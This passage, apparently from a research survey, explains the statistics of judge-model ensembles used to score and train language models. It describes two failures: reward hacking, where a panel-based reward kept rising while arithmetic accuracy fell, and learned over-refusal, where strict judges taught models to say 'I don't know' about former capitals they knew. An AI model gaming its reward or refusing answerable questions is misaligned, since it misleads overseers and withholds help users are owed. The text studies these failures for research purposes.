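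Some systems treat disagreement between judges as a warning sign. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this can detect. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus an error $c$ that all judges share and an error $u$ of its own, where $c$ and all the individual errors are independent. With $J$ judges,

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

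Adding judges reduces only the second part of the mean's error. Disagreement doesn't depend on $c$, so judges with a large shared error can agree closely.

No analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge rates confident answers one point too high, the scores are exactly what they would be if confident answers really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as running the code or asking people. But random noise in a single outside reference looks just like an error shared by all the judges, so Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the judges with two independent references.

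They also give an upper limit on how much the mean overrates the best-scoring of $K$ candidates. Under their assumptions about the errors, the limit grows with the square root of $\log K$, so searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises it by about 40%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model by rewarding it when a group of models judged its solutions to school arithmetic problems to be good. Learning was smoother than with a single evaluator, but when training was extended, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

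### How a shared error spreads through training

A model trained on a panel's verdicts can also learn a general rule from the panel's doubts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not. "I don't know" earned half a point. Yue and Vance made the judges strict because lenient ones taught the models to answer everything.

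The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that the model answered correctly. Strict judges from four developers rejected many of the same correct answers, and a majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12. The two models tested were then trained on the panel's verdicts. On questions that weren't in the training data, they refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known before training.

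The researchers confirmed the cause by setting verdicts by hand. Changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers, from all accepted to all rejected, raised one model's refusals from 5% to 90%. The models hadn't forgotten the capitals. When a single strict judge had caused the refusals, blocking the words "I don't know" led the models to give the right answer at least 90% of the time. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem, because the judges changed which questions the models refused more than how many.

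Yue and Vance got better results without judges. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model, then rewarded the model for giving its most common answer and for saying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. On new questions, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers, and the models still named about nine in ten of the former capitals they had known. The method can only teach a model to use what it already knows, so it can't correct an error that the model makes consistently.
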